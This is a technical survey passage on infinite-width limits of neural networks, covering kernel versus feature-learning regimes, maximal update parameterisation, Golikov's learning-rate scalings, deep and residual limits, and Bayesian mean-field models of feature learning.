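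The multiplicity p of an activation is the order of its first non-zero derivative at zero, which is 1 for tanh and 2 for z·tanh(z). Experiments that Xu, Zhang and Zhou review suggest that neurons condense onto at most 2p directions. When 100 neurons were trained on a sine function, they gathered at one pair of opposite directions with tanh and at two pairs with z·tanh(z).

The case p = 2 is easy to work out. For small weights z·tanh(z) is close to z². The earlier equation for the input weights under σ(z) = z² therefore applies, with errors of −y:

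dw/dt = 2a M w, where M is the average of y_i x_i x_iᵀ.

Neurons with a > 0 turn towards the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, and neurons with a < 0 turn towards the one with the smallest, in either orientation. If these eigenvalues have opposite signs, both groups grow, giving two pairs of directions. The weights also escape from zero much more slowly, because they now grow at a speed proportional to the square of their size. For weights of initial size s, the waiting time is proportional to 1/s instead of log(1/s), so weights of size 0.0001 need a time of order 10,000 instead of about 9.

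### Weight decay removes the boundary

The phase diagram describes training on the data loss alone. In practice, people often add weight decay, a penalty equal to λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights, which continually pulls the weights towards zero. Xu, Lin and colleagues show that this can produce condensation even when training starts in the linear regime.

Their networks have no output factor, and both layers start at the same size. In the coordinates of the phase diagram, their theorem about the first stage of training covers γ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, with γ′ = 0. The network first fits the data while its kernel barely changes, as expected. But the errors do not go to zero. They settle where the pull of the data balances the decay, at approximately

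−λ (K + λI)^(−1) y,

where K is the current kernel matrix. The weights then slowly shrink, and so does K, which makes the remaining errors larger. These errors exert a growing pull on the directions of the neurons. The difference a² − |w|², which is constant without weight decay, shrinks like e^(−2λt), so the two layers also become balanced.

In an experiment with 200 neurons and four training points, the training loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, while the neurons' directions were still widely scattered. The neurons' contributions stopped shrinking around epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000, the active neurons had formed two tight groups, matching the two ReLU functions that made up the target. The test error fell long after the training error did.

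The later stages rest on assumptions drawn from such experiments, for example that neurons no longer switch on or off for any training point. The paper's stated main point is the link between weight decay and directions, not the proofs. Still, the phase diagram has a basic limitation, because its theorem for the linear regime bounds how far the weights move over unlimited time, and no such bound can hold when weight decay keeps shrinking them. Xu, Zhang and Zhou report that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also causes condensation without small initial weights.

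### Golikov's limits with a free learning rate

Under gradient flow, changing the learning rate only rescales time. With a fixed number of discrete steps, the learning rate is a separate choice. Golikov studies this case for classification with labels ±1 and the cross-entropy loss log(1 + e^(−yf)). He lets the learning rate scale as η ~ N^q, with the same exponent q for both layers in the notation with an explicit output factor.

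The loss matters because its derivative with respect to the output,

−y / (1 + e^(yf)),

never exceeds 1 in size. If the output vanishes, the derivative is −y/2. If the output diverges, the derivative is 0 for correctly classified examples and −y for misclassified ones. Training remains well defined in both cases, whereas under the squared loss a diverging output would mean a diverging gradient.

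Golikov therefore asks only that one step change the output by an amount comparable to the output itself. This requires

α − 1/2 ≤ q ≤ α.

Above this band, each step moves the weights by N^(q−α), which grows with width, and the movement compounds from step to step. Below the band, a step changes the output by N^(q−2α+1), which is negligible next to the initial output N^(1/2−α), so the network never learns. (In real training, stability also limits the constant in front of N^q.)

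Golikov divides this band with four conditions. Three appeared earlier: the initial output is of order one if α = 1/2, the learning rate times the initial NTK is of order one if q = 2α − 1, and the kernel changes by a relative amount of order one if q = α. The fourth is that the learning rate times the initial NTK has the same order as the initial output, which holds if q = α − 1/2.

The lines q = α − 1/2 and q = α are the edges of the band. Two more lines cross the band from the kernel limit (α = 1/2, q = 0) on the lower edge. The line α = 1/2 meets the upper edge at (1/2, 1/2), and the line q = 2α − 1 meets it at the mean-field limit (1, 1). These four lines divide the band into three areas, seven line segments and three points. All scalings in one of these 13 pieces lead to the same limiting equations, once the constants are fixed. The exponents between 1/2 and 1 with q = 2α − 1 form one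 of the segments.

In eight of the limits, q is below α and the kernel stays constant up to an overall power of N. The random initial function remains comparable to what training adds on the lower edge of the band, but becomes negligible inside it.

The five limits on the upper edge have moving neurons and differ only in the size of the output:

| α, with q = α | Initial output | Output after the first step | Pull of an example after the first step |
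|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | diverges | diverges | full if misclassified, otherwise none |
| 1/2 | random, order one | diverges | full if misclassified, otherwise none |
| between 1/2 and 1 | vanishes | diverges | full if misclassified, otherwise none |
| 1 | vanishes | order one | depends on the output |
| above 1 | vanishes | vanishes | always half |

The row for α = 1/2 is the diverging limit described earlier, which Golikov calls "sym-default". The common default, which combines He's initial weights with a fixed learning rate, differs only in that its output weights effectively start at zero. Luo and colleagues place He's rule in the linear regime, where the input weights stay frozen. This is compatible with the divergence because their result is for gradient flow, which corresponds to steps small enough for the output to change smoothly. Here that means a learning rate of order 1/N,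 and a fixed rate is N times larger.

The last row looks different from the condensed regime, although both concern exponents above 1. In Golikov's limit, the output stays at zero and the loss gradient with respect to each example's output stays constant, so training never leaves its early stage. Luo and colleagues allow unlimited training time. A finite network escapes from zero in a time of order log N, which exceeds any fixed number of steps once N is large enough.

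The classification assumes that each step draws separate random examples for the two layers, which ordinary training does not do. It also covers only networks with a single hidden layer, whereas a deep network has an exponent for every layer.

### A mean-field limit that keeps its random start

A real network seems to have all of these properties, but no choice of α and q provides them all. The kernel limit lacks only the changing kernel. In the mean-field limit the initial output vanishes, and in the sym-default limit the output diverges after one step. For each of the other ten limits, at least one of these three has every property that it has.

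Golikov therefore changes the model. Start from a reference network of width N_0, and let M = N/N_0 be the factor by which one widens it. The "initialization-corrected mean-field" model is

f(x) = s M^(−1) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x) + s (M^(−1/2) − M^(−1)) Σ_i a_i(0) σ(w_i(0)·x),

with a constant s and a learning rate proportional to M. The first sum is an ordinary mean-field network. The second is a copy of the same network with its weights frozen at their initial values. Before training the two sums are equal, so the M^(−1) terms cancel and leave a random function of order one, as in the kernel limit. During training only the first sum changes, and its neurons move as at α = 1. When M = 1 the second term is zero, so the reference network itself is unchanged. Widening it from 128 to 65,536 neurons gives M = 512, and the two prefactors are then 0.002 and 0.042 times s.

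Golikov trained a 128-neuron reference network to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images and compared its outputs on test images with those of the different limits. He fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of ten runs of each model and measured the divergence between the reference network's fit and each limit's. The kernel limit followed the reference network well for only about 20 steps. The mean-field limit was far off at first, because it starts from zero, but was closer than the kernel limit after step 80. Under the default scaling, both the outputs and the divergence blew up. The corrected model stayed close to the reference network throughout.

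This makes the corrected model a better description of a 128-neuron network, but not necessarily a better classifier. Its frozen random function never goes away, so training has to cancel it on the training images. On new images, it can still cause differences between random seeds that the plain mean-field limit does not have.

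## Deep networks: one exponent per layer

A network with several hidden layers sums over N neurons more than once, so each layer needs its own exponent. Dividing every sum by N, the obvious extension of α = 1, fails in networks with three or more hidden layers. The maximal update parameterisation (μP) instead scales the sums between hidden layers by 1/√N and only the output sum by 1/N.

With L hidden layers of N neurons each, the network is

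h_1 = W_1 x, h_ℓ = W_ℓ σ(h_(ℓ−1)) for ℓ = 2, …, L, and f(x) = W_(L+1) σ(h_L).

W_1 has N rows and d columns, the middle matrices W_2 to W_L are N by N, and the output layer W_(L+1) is a single row. These matrices include any scaling factors, so dividing a sum by N means the matrix has entries of size 1/N.

### Why dividing by N in every layer stops learning

Take three hidden layers, independent initial weights with mean zero, and an activation such as tanh, with σ(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero. A neuron in the second layer averages N random terms of order one, so its input has size N^(−1/2). The third layer averages terms that are already this small and loses another factor of √N. Gradients lose the same factor each time they pass back through a middle matrix. For N = 10,000 the sizes are:

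| Hidden layer | Response | N times the gradient of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Gradient descent changes each matrix in proportion to the response below it and the gradient above it. W_2 gets a full response from layer 1, but both the gradient at layer 2 and the response that layer 2 passes to W_3 are a hundred times too small, even though W_3 gets a full gradient. With the usual mean-field learning rates, the first step therefore changes the output by only about 1/N. Networks with two hidden layers avoid this problem because their single middle matrix has a full response below it and a full gradient above it.

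In *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021) prove that with three or more hidden layers and a smooth activation with σ(0) = 0, the output of the infinitely wide network is still zero after any fixed number of training steps. In *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, Nguyen and Pham (2020) find a more general collapse. If the initial weights are independent and the biases start out constant, all the weights of a matrix deep inside the network shift by the same amount, so its N² weights act as one parameter. With a centred initialization and σ(0) = 0, this shift is zero.

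A finite network does eventually move. With three hidden layers, W_2 and W_3 each grow at a speed proportional to the other's effect on the signal, so both grow exponentially from a size of N^(−1/2). By power counting, the network takes about (1/2) log N units of time to move, or 4.6 units when N is 10,000. Each further layer multiplies the speed by another small factor, so with L > 3 hidden layers the time is of order N^((L−3)/2), or about 33,000 units for six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

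### A large first step

Larger learning rates can compensate for the small gradients, but only at the first step. For ReLU networks, Hajjar and colleagues calculate that the first step's learning rates must be larger than the later ones by a factor of N^((L−2)/2) for the middle matrices and N^((L−1)/2) for the first and output layers. With three hidden layers and N = 10,000, these factors are 100 and 10,000. After this step, responses and gradients are of order one throughout the network, so a second step at the same rates would be far too large. For activations such as the square of ReLU, they prove that no learning-rate exponents suit both of the first two steps.

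After the large step, the random initial entries of the middle matrices contribute only order N^(−1/2) to the next layer's inputs, while the update contributes order one. In the limit, the network therefore behaves like a μP network whose initial middle weights are removed after the first step.

Hajjar and colleagues trained networks with six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons for 600 steps on MNIST, with these test accuracies in per cent:

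| Scaling | ReLU | GELU | ELU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N, ordinary steps | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 1/N, large first step | 11.3 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 93.2 |
| μP | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 90.5 |

ELU is another activation that resembles ReLU for positive inputs. With ordinary steps, the network's accuracy stayed at chance, as the long wait would suggest. The large first step worked for every activation except ReLU, which also stayed at chance on CIFAR-10. ReLU probably failed because, after one step, the last ReLU layers' responses to 5,000 different images were all multiples of a single vector. Under μP, the random initial matrices remain and keep the responses varied.

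Two other ways of moving the network away from its starting point did much worse. Giving the initial weights a non-zero mean makes all neurons in a middle layer respond identically, and the best such network reached 20.9 per cent accuracy. Leaving the biases undivided by N restores the size of the responses, but the random biases outweigh the input, and accuracy did not exceed 11.3 per cent.

### Correlated initial weights

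Another remedy is to keep the factor 1/N but make the initial weights dependent. Nguyen and Pham assign each neuron a random label and make the weight between two neurons a function of their labels. For example, with labels c between 0 and 1, the weight from neuron c to neuron c′ could be cos(2π(c − c′)). The average over c then tends to an integral that generally differs between receiving neurons, whereas independent weights would average to zero.

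*A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Pham and Nguyen, 2020) uses this construction to prove global convergence at any depth, under a condition called bidirectional diversity. Roughly, for every possible pattern of incoming and outgoing weights, some neurons must start close to that pattern. The single cosine function above does not meet this condition.

If training converges, the output weights stop changing, and the errors are then uncorrelated with the response of every neuron in the last hidden layer. If these responses are rich enough to approximate any function of the input, no systematic error can remain. Diversity in both directions guarantees this richness at every finite time, because running the training equations backwards from any desired pattern gives a starting point that leads to it.

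The theorem assumes bounded activations such as tanh, a loss with a bounded derivative, and convergence of the weights in a specific sense. The loss need not be convex. For two hidden layers, ordinary independent weights are enough. *Global Convergence of Three-layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime* (2021) used them to prove the first such guarantee for stochastic gradient descent, though without a convergence rate.

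### Yang and Hu's conditions for a usable limit

μP keeps independent weights and constant learning rates. To find it, Yang and Hu classify all the ways to scale a deep network by powers of N. Each layer has two exponents, a_ℓ and b_ℓ, and the whole network shares a third, c. The weights are W_ℓ = N^(−a_ℓ) w_ℓ, the trainable w_ℓ start as Gaussians of size N^(−b_ℓ), and the learning rate is ηN^(−c). Raising a_ℓ and lowering b_ℓ by the same amount keeps the initial W_ℓ but slows its training, so this scheme already allows a separate learning rate for each layer.

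Only two combinations of the exponents per layer affect the result. The entries of W_ℓ start at size N^(−p_ℓ) with p_ℓ = a_ℓ + b_ℓ, and W_ℓ itself trains at rate N^(−u_ℓ) with u_ℓ = 2a_ℓ + c. For the output layer, we write p and u without an index.

At initialization, hidden responses of order one require p_1 = 0 and p_ℓ = 1/2 for the middle matrices, whose sums have N random terms. The output exponent p must be at least 1/2 to keep the output from diverging. These conditions rule out scaling every layer by 1/N.

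During training, the gradient at the last hidden layer has the size of the output weights. These start at N^(−p) and change by N^(−u), so their size is N^(−min(p, u)), and the gradient keeps this size on its way back through the middle matrices. The update of a middle matrix acts on N responses that all contribute in the same direction, which gives an extra factor of N. The inputs of layer ℓ therefore change by N^(−m_ℓ), where

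m_ℓ = min(p, u) + u_ℓ − 1 for the middle matrices, and m_1 = min(p, u) + u_1.

The first layer lacks the −1 because it sums over d inputs instead of N neurons. Let m be the smallest of these exponents. Changes in the output weights alter the output by N^(1−u), and changes in the hidden responses alter it by N^(1−p−m).

Yang and Hu prove that a parameterisation is stable, meaning that nothing diverges with width, exactly when the starting conditions hold and

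m ≥ 0, u ≥ 1 and p + m ≥ 1.

It is non-trivial, meaning that the output changes at all, exactly when at least one of the last two is an equality.

For one hidden layer with output factor N^(−α) and learning rate N^(2α−1), these formulas give p = α, u = 1 and u_1 = 1 − 2α, so m = 1 − α for α up to 1. This is the earlier result that neurons move by N^(α−1). The stable range is α from 1/2 to 1.

### Kernel limit or feature learning, but not both

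Every stable, non-trivial parameterisation has either m > 0 or m = 0. Yang and Hu prove that the infinite-width limit is a kernel method when m > 0 and learns features when m = 0. They define a kernel limit as one where each step changes the output by −η times a fixed kernel times the derivative of the loss, and feature learning as an order-one change in the last hidden responses. The theorem therefore rules out a limit that meets both definitions or neither, which the definitions alone do not.

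If m is positive, the changes in each neuron's input vanish and the activation acts like its tangent line. Doubling η then doubles the change in the output, as the kernel rule requires. If m is zero, doubling η may double the change in a neuron's input, but tanh saturates, so the change in its output less than doubles. This argument needs a nonlinear activation, because in a linear network where only a middle matrix trains, the features change but the output still follows a fixed kernel. The theorem covers tanh and a smooth approximation of ReLU.

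A feature-learning limit must start from the zero function. When features move (m = 0), stability requires p ≥ 1, so the initial output has size at most N^(−1/2) and vanishes as N grows. The conflict Golikov found between a random initial function and moving features therefore persists at every depth.

The theorem also has a consequence for pretraining, in which a network learns one task and then uses its features for another. In a kernel limit, pretraining leaves the random initial features unchanged. Yang and Hu prove that replacing the last layer and training on a new task gives no better result than starting from random weights, even if all layers train.

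The dichotomy applies to a fixed number of steps as N grows, so it does not rule out a finite network leaving the kernel regime after a time of order log N.

### Deriving μP

μP follows from asking every layer to learn as much as stability allows. Each hidden layer's own update should change its inputs by order one, so m_ℓ = 0 for all ℓ. Changes in the output weights and changes in the hidden responses should both affect the output, so u = 1 and p + m = 1. Since m = 0, p = 1, and the formulas for m_ℓ then give u_ℓ = 0 for the middle matrices and u_1 = −1. No freedom remains, so the solution is unique up to the trade-off between a_ℓ, b_ℓ and c.

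The table compares it with other rules for plain gradient descent. Each cell lists the first layer, then the middle matrices, then the output layer.

| Rule | Size of initial weights | Learning rates | Change in hidden responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 1, N^(−1/2), N^(−1/2) | 1, N^(−1), N^(−1) | N^(−1/2) |
| Standard | 1, N^(−1/2), N^(−1/2) | N^(−1) for all | N^(−1/2) |
| 1/N in every layer | 1, N^(−1), N^(−1) | N, 1, N^(−1) | vanishes if L ≥ 3 |
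| μP | 1, N^(−1/2), N^(−1) | N, 1, N^(−1) | 1 |

A network with one hidden layer has no middle matrices. In μP, its input weights have size 1 and learning rate N, and its output weights have size 1/N and learning rate 1/N. This is the α = 1 network with its output factor moved into the weights. In deeper networks, μP differs from scaling by 1/N in every layer only in the initial size of the middle weights.

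The standard rule, the usual software default, needs a learning rate that falls like 1/N, as it does with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu checked this on CIFAR-10 with two hidden ReLU layers. The largest usable learning rate fell like 1/N under the standard rule and stayed constant under μP, which is why practitioners can tune the μP learning rate on narrow networks and reuse it on wider ones.

In a deep μP network, features can change while most individual weights barely move. With N = 10,000, the entries of a middle matrix start at a typical size of 0.01 and change by about 0.0001, or one per cent. These changes reinforce each other, so a sum of 10,000 of them is of order one. The sum of the initial entries is also of order one, because they are random and largely cancel. A small relative change in the weights therefore doesn't prove kernel behaviour.

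The spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, measures this better. It is about 2 for the initial middle matrix and about 1 for the update. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) characterises μP by a condition on such norms and proves that, for almost every learning rate, μP is the only stable parameterisation of this family that satisfies the condition throughout training. The result also covers convolutional networks, transformers and adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

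### Which layer's exponent matters most

μP has different exponents in different layers, and Yu and Spiliopoulos test the effect of each one separately. In *Normalization effects on deep neural networks*, they study two hidden layers of widths N_1 and N_2, with output factors N_1^(−α_1) and N_2^(−α_2). They hold N_1 fixed and let N_2 grow. The variance of the output then falls like N_2^(−(2α_2−1)), the same power as with one hidden layer, while α_1 enters only through bounded terms. In this limit, the exponent at the output matters most.

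The theorem holds N_1 fixed, so it cannot show what happens when both layers become wide. The first layer contributes nothing to the limiting kernel, because its contribution contains the average initial output weight, which is zero by assumption.

On MNIST, test accuracy was likewise most sensitive to the output exponent, and it was highest when all exponents were 1. This held even with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, although Hajjar and colleagues prove that the infinite-width limit of such a network never learns. The two results are compatible because, at width 100, each middle layer shrinks the signal only tenfold, and the estimated wait before learning starts is a few hundred steps. Yu and Spiliopoulos trained for 1,500 epochs, or 4.5 million steps.

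### Depth that grows with width

Yaida derives a family of scalings by requiring that signals neither explode nor vanish as they pass through the layers, and that every layer contribute equally to the NTK. With output weights of size N^(−α), equal contributions require learning rates of N^(2α−1) for the first layer, N^(2α−2) for the middle matrices and N^(−1) for the output. The family runs from the NTK scaling at α = 1/2 to μP at α = 1. At fixed depth, only μP learns features in the infinite-width limit, but greater depth can make up for a smaller α.

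The leading effect of feature learning is proportional to

L / N^(2(1−α)).

Keeping the ratio constant requires the depth L to grow like N at α = 1/2 and like √N at α = 3/4. If a network with ten layers of 10,000 neurons becomes four times as wide, it needs 40 layers at α = 1/2, 20 at α = 3/4 and still ten at α = 1. The ratio is 0.001 at α = 1/2 and 0.1 at α = 3/4, so these networks learn features to different degrees. Yaida's calculation expands in powers of 1/N and is not a convergence proof, but it shows that an infinitely wide network need not behave like a kernel method if its depth grows too.

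### Following features through many layers

One fixed kernel describes all of training in a kernel limit, but describing a deep feature-learning limit requires tracking the distribution of responses in every layer. Yang and Hu use the fact that the neurons in a wide layer behave like independent draws from a common distribution, so a single random variable can represent the whole layer. Backpropagation complicates this because it multiplies by the transpose of the same W_ℓ that carried the signal forward, which makes responses and gradients correlated.

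Dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, accounts for this correlation explicitly by describing each layer with one typical neuron that receives random signals from the layers below and above. Correlation kernels specify how these signals vary between inputs and training times, and response functions account for the reuse of W_ℓ. The kernels are averages over neurons whose behaviour depends on the kernels, so one has to solve for both together, for example by guessing the kernels, simulating neurons and updating the guess. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) regard the theory as an insightful heuristic and prove in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* that the problem becomes simpler in very deep residual networks.

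A residual network adds a small change to its hidden vector at each layer:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (1/√(LN)) W_ℓ σ(h_(ℓ−1)),

where the entries of W_ℓ start as standard Gaussians. The output has a factor 1/N, and the learning rate is proportional to N. The factor 1/√L keeps the sum of L independent random changes of order one.

Before training, each entry of h_ℓ follows a random walk as ℓ increases. This walk becomes a continuous random path as N and L go to infinity. The squared distance between the finite network's distribution and this limit is at most of order 1/N + 1/L. The correlation from reusing W_ℓ shrinks like 1/N at every depth.

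During training, part of this correlation remains even at infinite width. But its effect per layer is only of order 1/L², while the main effect of gradient descent is of order 1/L. Over 100 layers, the correlation's effect adds up to about 0.01 and the main effect to about 1. In the limit of infinite depth, we can therefore treat the backward pass as starting from an independent copy of the weights.

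Yao and colleagues tested this by training networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10 with such an independent copy. The copy noticeably changed the loss curves of ordinary deep networks, but those of residual networks with the 1/√L factor stayed close to normal even at moderate depth. The theorem assumes that certain covariances stay non-degenerate during training, and it covers only residual blocks with a single weight matrix, while transformer blocks contain several.

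### Global convergence with noise

None of the limit theorems for μP shows that training reaches a global minimum. The noisy training of Tsipory and colleagues does have such a guarantee for finite deep networks under the standard and NTK parameterisations. They choose the penalty on the weights to match the initial Gaussian distribution. An inequality inspired by the second law of thermodynamics then limits how much more likely any event can become during training than it was at the start. A nearly singular kernel matrix is extremely rare in a wide random network, so it remains rare throughout training.

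The expected loss approaches its floor exponentially, at a rate proportional to λ1N/n in the standard parameterisation, where λ1 is again the smallest eigenvalue of the first-layer kernel. Unlike the guaranteed rates for mean-field Langevin dynamics, this rate does not depend on the strength of the noise.

The theorem assumes the squared loss, inputs of equal length, hidden layers of equal width and a fixed depth. The activation must be smooth with σ(0) = 0, and in the last hidden layer it must also be bounded. For a single hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues also prove that the loss goes to zero if the noise is eventually switched off.

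## Bayesian calculations across the range of exponents

Bayesian learning assigns probabilities to weights given the data. It starts from a prior, here the Gaussian distribution of the initial weights, and multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by a factor that falls as its training error rises. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. Because this calculation does not use gradient descent, there is no training path and no learning rate to scale.

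With n examples and the squared loss, the posterior is

p(θ) ∝ p_0(θ) exp(−(1/(2κ²n)) Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j)²),

where p_0 is the prior and κ is the noise strength. A small κ leaves only networks that fit the data well, while a large κ leaves the posterior close to the prior. Gradient descent samples from this distribution in the long run if every step also includes weight decay and Gaussian noise in the right proportions. The weights then never settle, and they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

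Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, apply this to a network with one hidden layer whose output is multiplied by N^(−α), so a single calculation covers the whole range of exponents.

### One neuron in the average field of the others

Squaring the output f produces products of different neurons' outputs, so the posterior couples every pair of neurons. Göring and colleagues simplify it by replacing the other neurons with their average effect. Each neuron then sees only the average prediction f̄, and its own posterior is

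−ln p(a, w) = a²/(2σ_a²) + d|w|²/(2σ_w²) + a² q(w)/(2κ²N^(2α)) − a R(w)/(κ²N^α) + constant,

q(w) = (1/n) Σ_j σ(w·x_j)² and R(w) = (1/n) Σ_j (y_j − f̄(x_j)) σ(w·x_j).

The first two terms are the prior, with variance σ_a² for the output weight and σ_w²/d for each input weight. The third term penalises large responses, and the last favours neurons whose responses correlate with the remaining errors.

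The average prediction must in turn equal the sum of what the neurons contribute:

f̄(x) = N^(1−α) E[a σ(w·x)].

This is the self-consistency equation. One can solve it by repeatedly updating a guess for f̄. For a given w, the output weight a is Gaussian, and averaging over it gives

f̄(x) = (N^(1−2α)/κ²) E[ R(w) σ(w·x) / (1/σ_a² + q(w)/(κ²N^(2α))) ].

At α = 1/2 with fixed κ, the data's effect on the distribution of w vanishes as N grows, so the input weights keep their prior distribution. The equation becomes linear in f̄, and at the training inputs its solution is

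f̄ = K (K + nκ²I)^(−1) y, with K(x, x′) = σ_a² E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)].

This is kernel ridge regression, which is kernel regression that allows some training error, with nκ² setting how much. The kernel K is the covariance of the untrained network's random output. It matches only the first of the NTK's two terms. The second term describes how the input weights move away from their initial values, and weight decay and noise eventually erase those values.

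### Why the noise must shrink with width

For any α above 1/2, the factor N^(1−2α)/κ² and the average prediction both go to zero as N grows at fixed κ. In the earlier example with the identity activation and one training point (x = 1, y = 1), the average prediction is 0.0001 when α = 1, κ = 1 and N = 10,000.

Keeping the data's influence therefore requires κ² to shrink like N^(1−2α), which is 1/N at α = 1. With this noise, the data multiply the prior probability of w by approximately

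exp(σ_a² R(w)² / (2κ⁴N^(2α))),

whose exponent is of order N^(−2(1−α)). The relative change of the NTK in gradient training has the same order. Bayesian learning thus puts the boundary of the kernel regime at α = 1 too.

In the identity example with κ² = N^(1−2α), the infinite-width prediction is 0.5 for 1/2 ≤ α < 1, the same as kernel ridge regression gives. At α = 1 it rises to 0.555 because the round cloud of neurons adapts, stretching to a standard deviation of 1.34 along one diagonal and shrinking to 0.83 along the other.

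### The transition at finite width

A finite network can learn features even at α = 1/2 if the noise is low enough. Göring and colleagues show this with sparse parity, a task in which each input has d entries of ±1 and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k entries determine the label.

Consider a ReLU neuron with weight s on each relevant entry and zero elsewhere. Its correlation with the label is Ds, where D depends only on k and equals −1/4 for k = 4. The prior lowers the neuron's log-probability by dks²/(2σ_w²). While the network has learned nothing, the data raise it by about σ_a²D²s²/(2κ⁴N^(2α)). Both terms grow like s², so s cancels from the comparison, and the data win if κ² is below

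κ_c² ≈ |D| σ_a σ_w / (√(dk) N^α).

The neurons stay near the prior until the noise falls below the critical value κ_c, when they align with the target and the prediction rises abruptly from near zero. The same happens when the training set grows past a critical size. The formula for κ_c assumes unlimited data and describes each neuron by its most probable weights. With d = 35, k = 4, 512 neurons, α = 1/2 and prior variances σ_a² = σ_w² = 1, it gives a κ_c of about 0.03.

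The next table compares this threshold with the noise level that preserves the data's influence in a kernel method, for N = 10,000 and all constants set to 1.

| Quantity | Power of N | α = 1/2 | α = 3/4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise κ² that keeps the data's influence | 1 − 2α | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Critical noise κ_c² for features | −α | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Change in the neurons' distribution at the first noise level | 2α − 2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

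When α < 1, lowering the noise produces kernel learning first and feature learning later, and the gap between the two noise thresholds widens with N. The thresholds coincide at α = 1. When α > 1, their order reverses. At the noise level where feature learning begins, a kernel method would still learn nothing from the data, so the network can learn only by aligning its neurons.

### What the simple theory misses

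Göring and colleagues compared the theory with 512-neuron ReLU networks trained by noisy gradient descent on the task with d = 35 and k = 4. The theory predicted roughly when learning would start. But after the transition, the networks' test error fell quickly, while the predicted error fell slowly.

In the trained networks, only 9 of the 512 neurons became strongly correlated with the target, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31. The theory draws all neurons from one distribution and applies the same average push towards alignment to each, so such specialized neurons are very rare in it. The proposed explanation is that a neuron with a slight head start receives larger gradients and reduces the error signal to the other neurons. Weight decay then outweighs the gradients of those other neurons and keeps their weights small.

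The remedy gives each input coordinate its own prior variance, which the calculation adjusts. In a wide network, the adjusted variance is close to the current mean square of the weights on that coordinate, so a small advantage for the relevant inputs reinforces itself. If the relevant inputs start with such an advantage, the critical κ² falls like 1/√k instead of 1/√(dk), which makes it about six times larger for d = 35. The modified theory closely matched the measured test errors over a range of dataset sizes and noise levels.

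The match supports this explanation but is not a derivation of it from the posterior. The trained networks' weight decay is the same for all inputs, and the adjustable variances substitute for the interactions that the simple theory removed. Göring and colleagues also expect the remedy to work best on tasks with few relevant inputs.

### Active and lazy directions

Vaintrob and Hänni ask which functions an infinitely wide network can learn from a reasonable number of examples. Their networks have fixed depth and use μP scaling. The posterior weights each network by exp(−Nβ × training error) for a constant β, so the noise falls as 1/N.

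These calculations describe a hidden layer by its kernel, the average over neurons of the product of a neuron's responses to two inputs. Each eigenfunction of this kernel is a direction in which the neurons' responses can vary. A direction is lazy if the neurons keep their prior distribution along it, and active if the data change that distribution.

Below α = 1, every direction is lazy and the learner is a fixed kernel. At α = 1, a few directions with large eigenvalues become active while the rest stay lazy. Above α = 1, the lazy directions together contribute less than the tolerated error, so only the active directions matter.

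The number of active directions stays manageable because the responses never exceed 1, so the eigenvalues add up to at most 1. At most 100 of them can therefore be 0.01 or larger, regardless of the network's width or the number of inputs.

The case α = 1 is the hardest to analyse because the training error, the prior's penalty on large weights and the entropy of the neurons' distribution all have the same order. The entropy becomes negligible when α is above 1, and the weight penalty becomes negligible when α is below 1. Vaintrob and Hänni published the result for α = 1 in June 2026, when their companion paper with the proofs for exponents above 1 was still in preparation.

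### Reduced entropy

Let L be the mean squared error over all 2^d inputs with entries ±1. The reduced entropy of a target function y at accuracy ε is

s(y, ε) = lim sup −(1/N) log P_0(L ≤ ε) as N → ∞,

where P_0 is the probability under the prior. A random network of width N therefore happens to match the target with a probability of roughly e^(−Ns). The reduced entropy measures how hard a function is to represent, as a cost per neuron that no longer depends on the width.

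For the identity activation and the target y = x in one dimension, s can be calculated exactly. It approaches 0.38 as ε goes to zero, so 100 random neurons produce the right function with a probability of about e^(−38). Among these rare networks, the cloud of neurons has standard deviations of 1.62 and 0.79 along its two diagonals. Gradient flow at α = 1 reaches the same function with standard deviations of 1.55 and 0.64. These differ because conditioning on the function selects the distribution closest to the prior in relative entropy, whereas gradient flow can only stretch the cloud it starts with.

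### Learnability at infinite and polynomial width

The main theorem concerns a family of targets, one for each input dimension d, with values between −1 and 1. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of d. At α = 1 and fixed depth, these statements are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide Bayesian network reaches vanishing test error from polynomially many random examples.
- A Bayesian network of polynomial width does the same.
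- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with vanishing error.
- The reduced entropy of the target is polynomial.

Every target has a finite reduced entropy, because a network with about 2^d neurons can memorise it, so the theorem is useful mainly for targets whose reduced entropy is not exponential in d. Parities over many inputs are an important example, because small networks can compute them but fixed kernels need more than polynomially many examples to learn them. An infinitely wide Bayesian network therefore learns these parities from polynomially many examples at α = 1 but not in the kernel limit.

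Subsampling reduces an infinite-width network to polynomial width by drawing a limited number of neurons from the learned distribution. With one hidden layer and contributions between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 3,800 neurons reproduce the infinite network's output to within 0.1 on all of the roughly one million inputs for d = 20, with 99 per cent probability. For d = 40, about 6,600 neurons are enough for a trillion inputs, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

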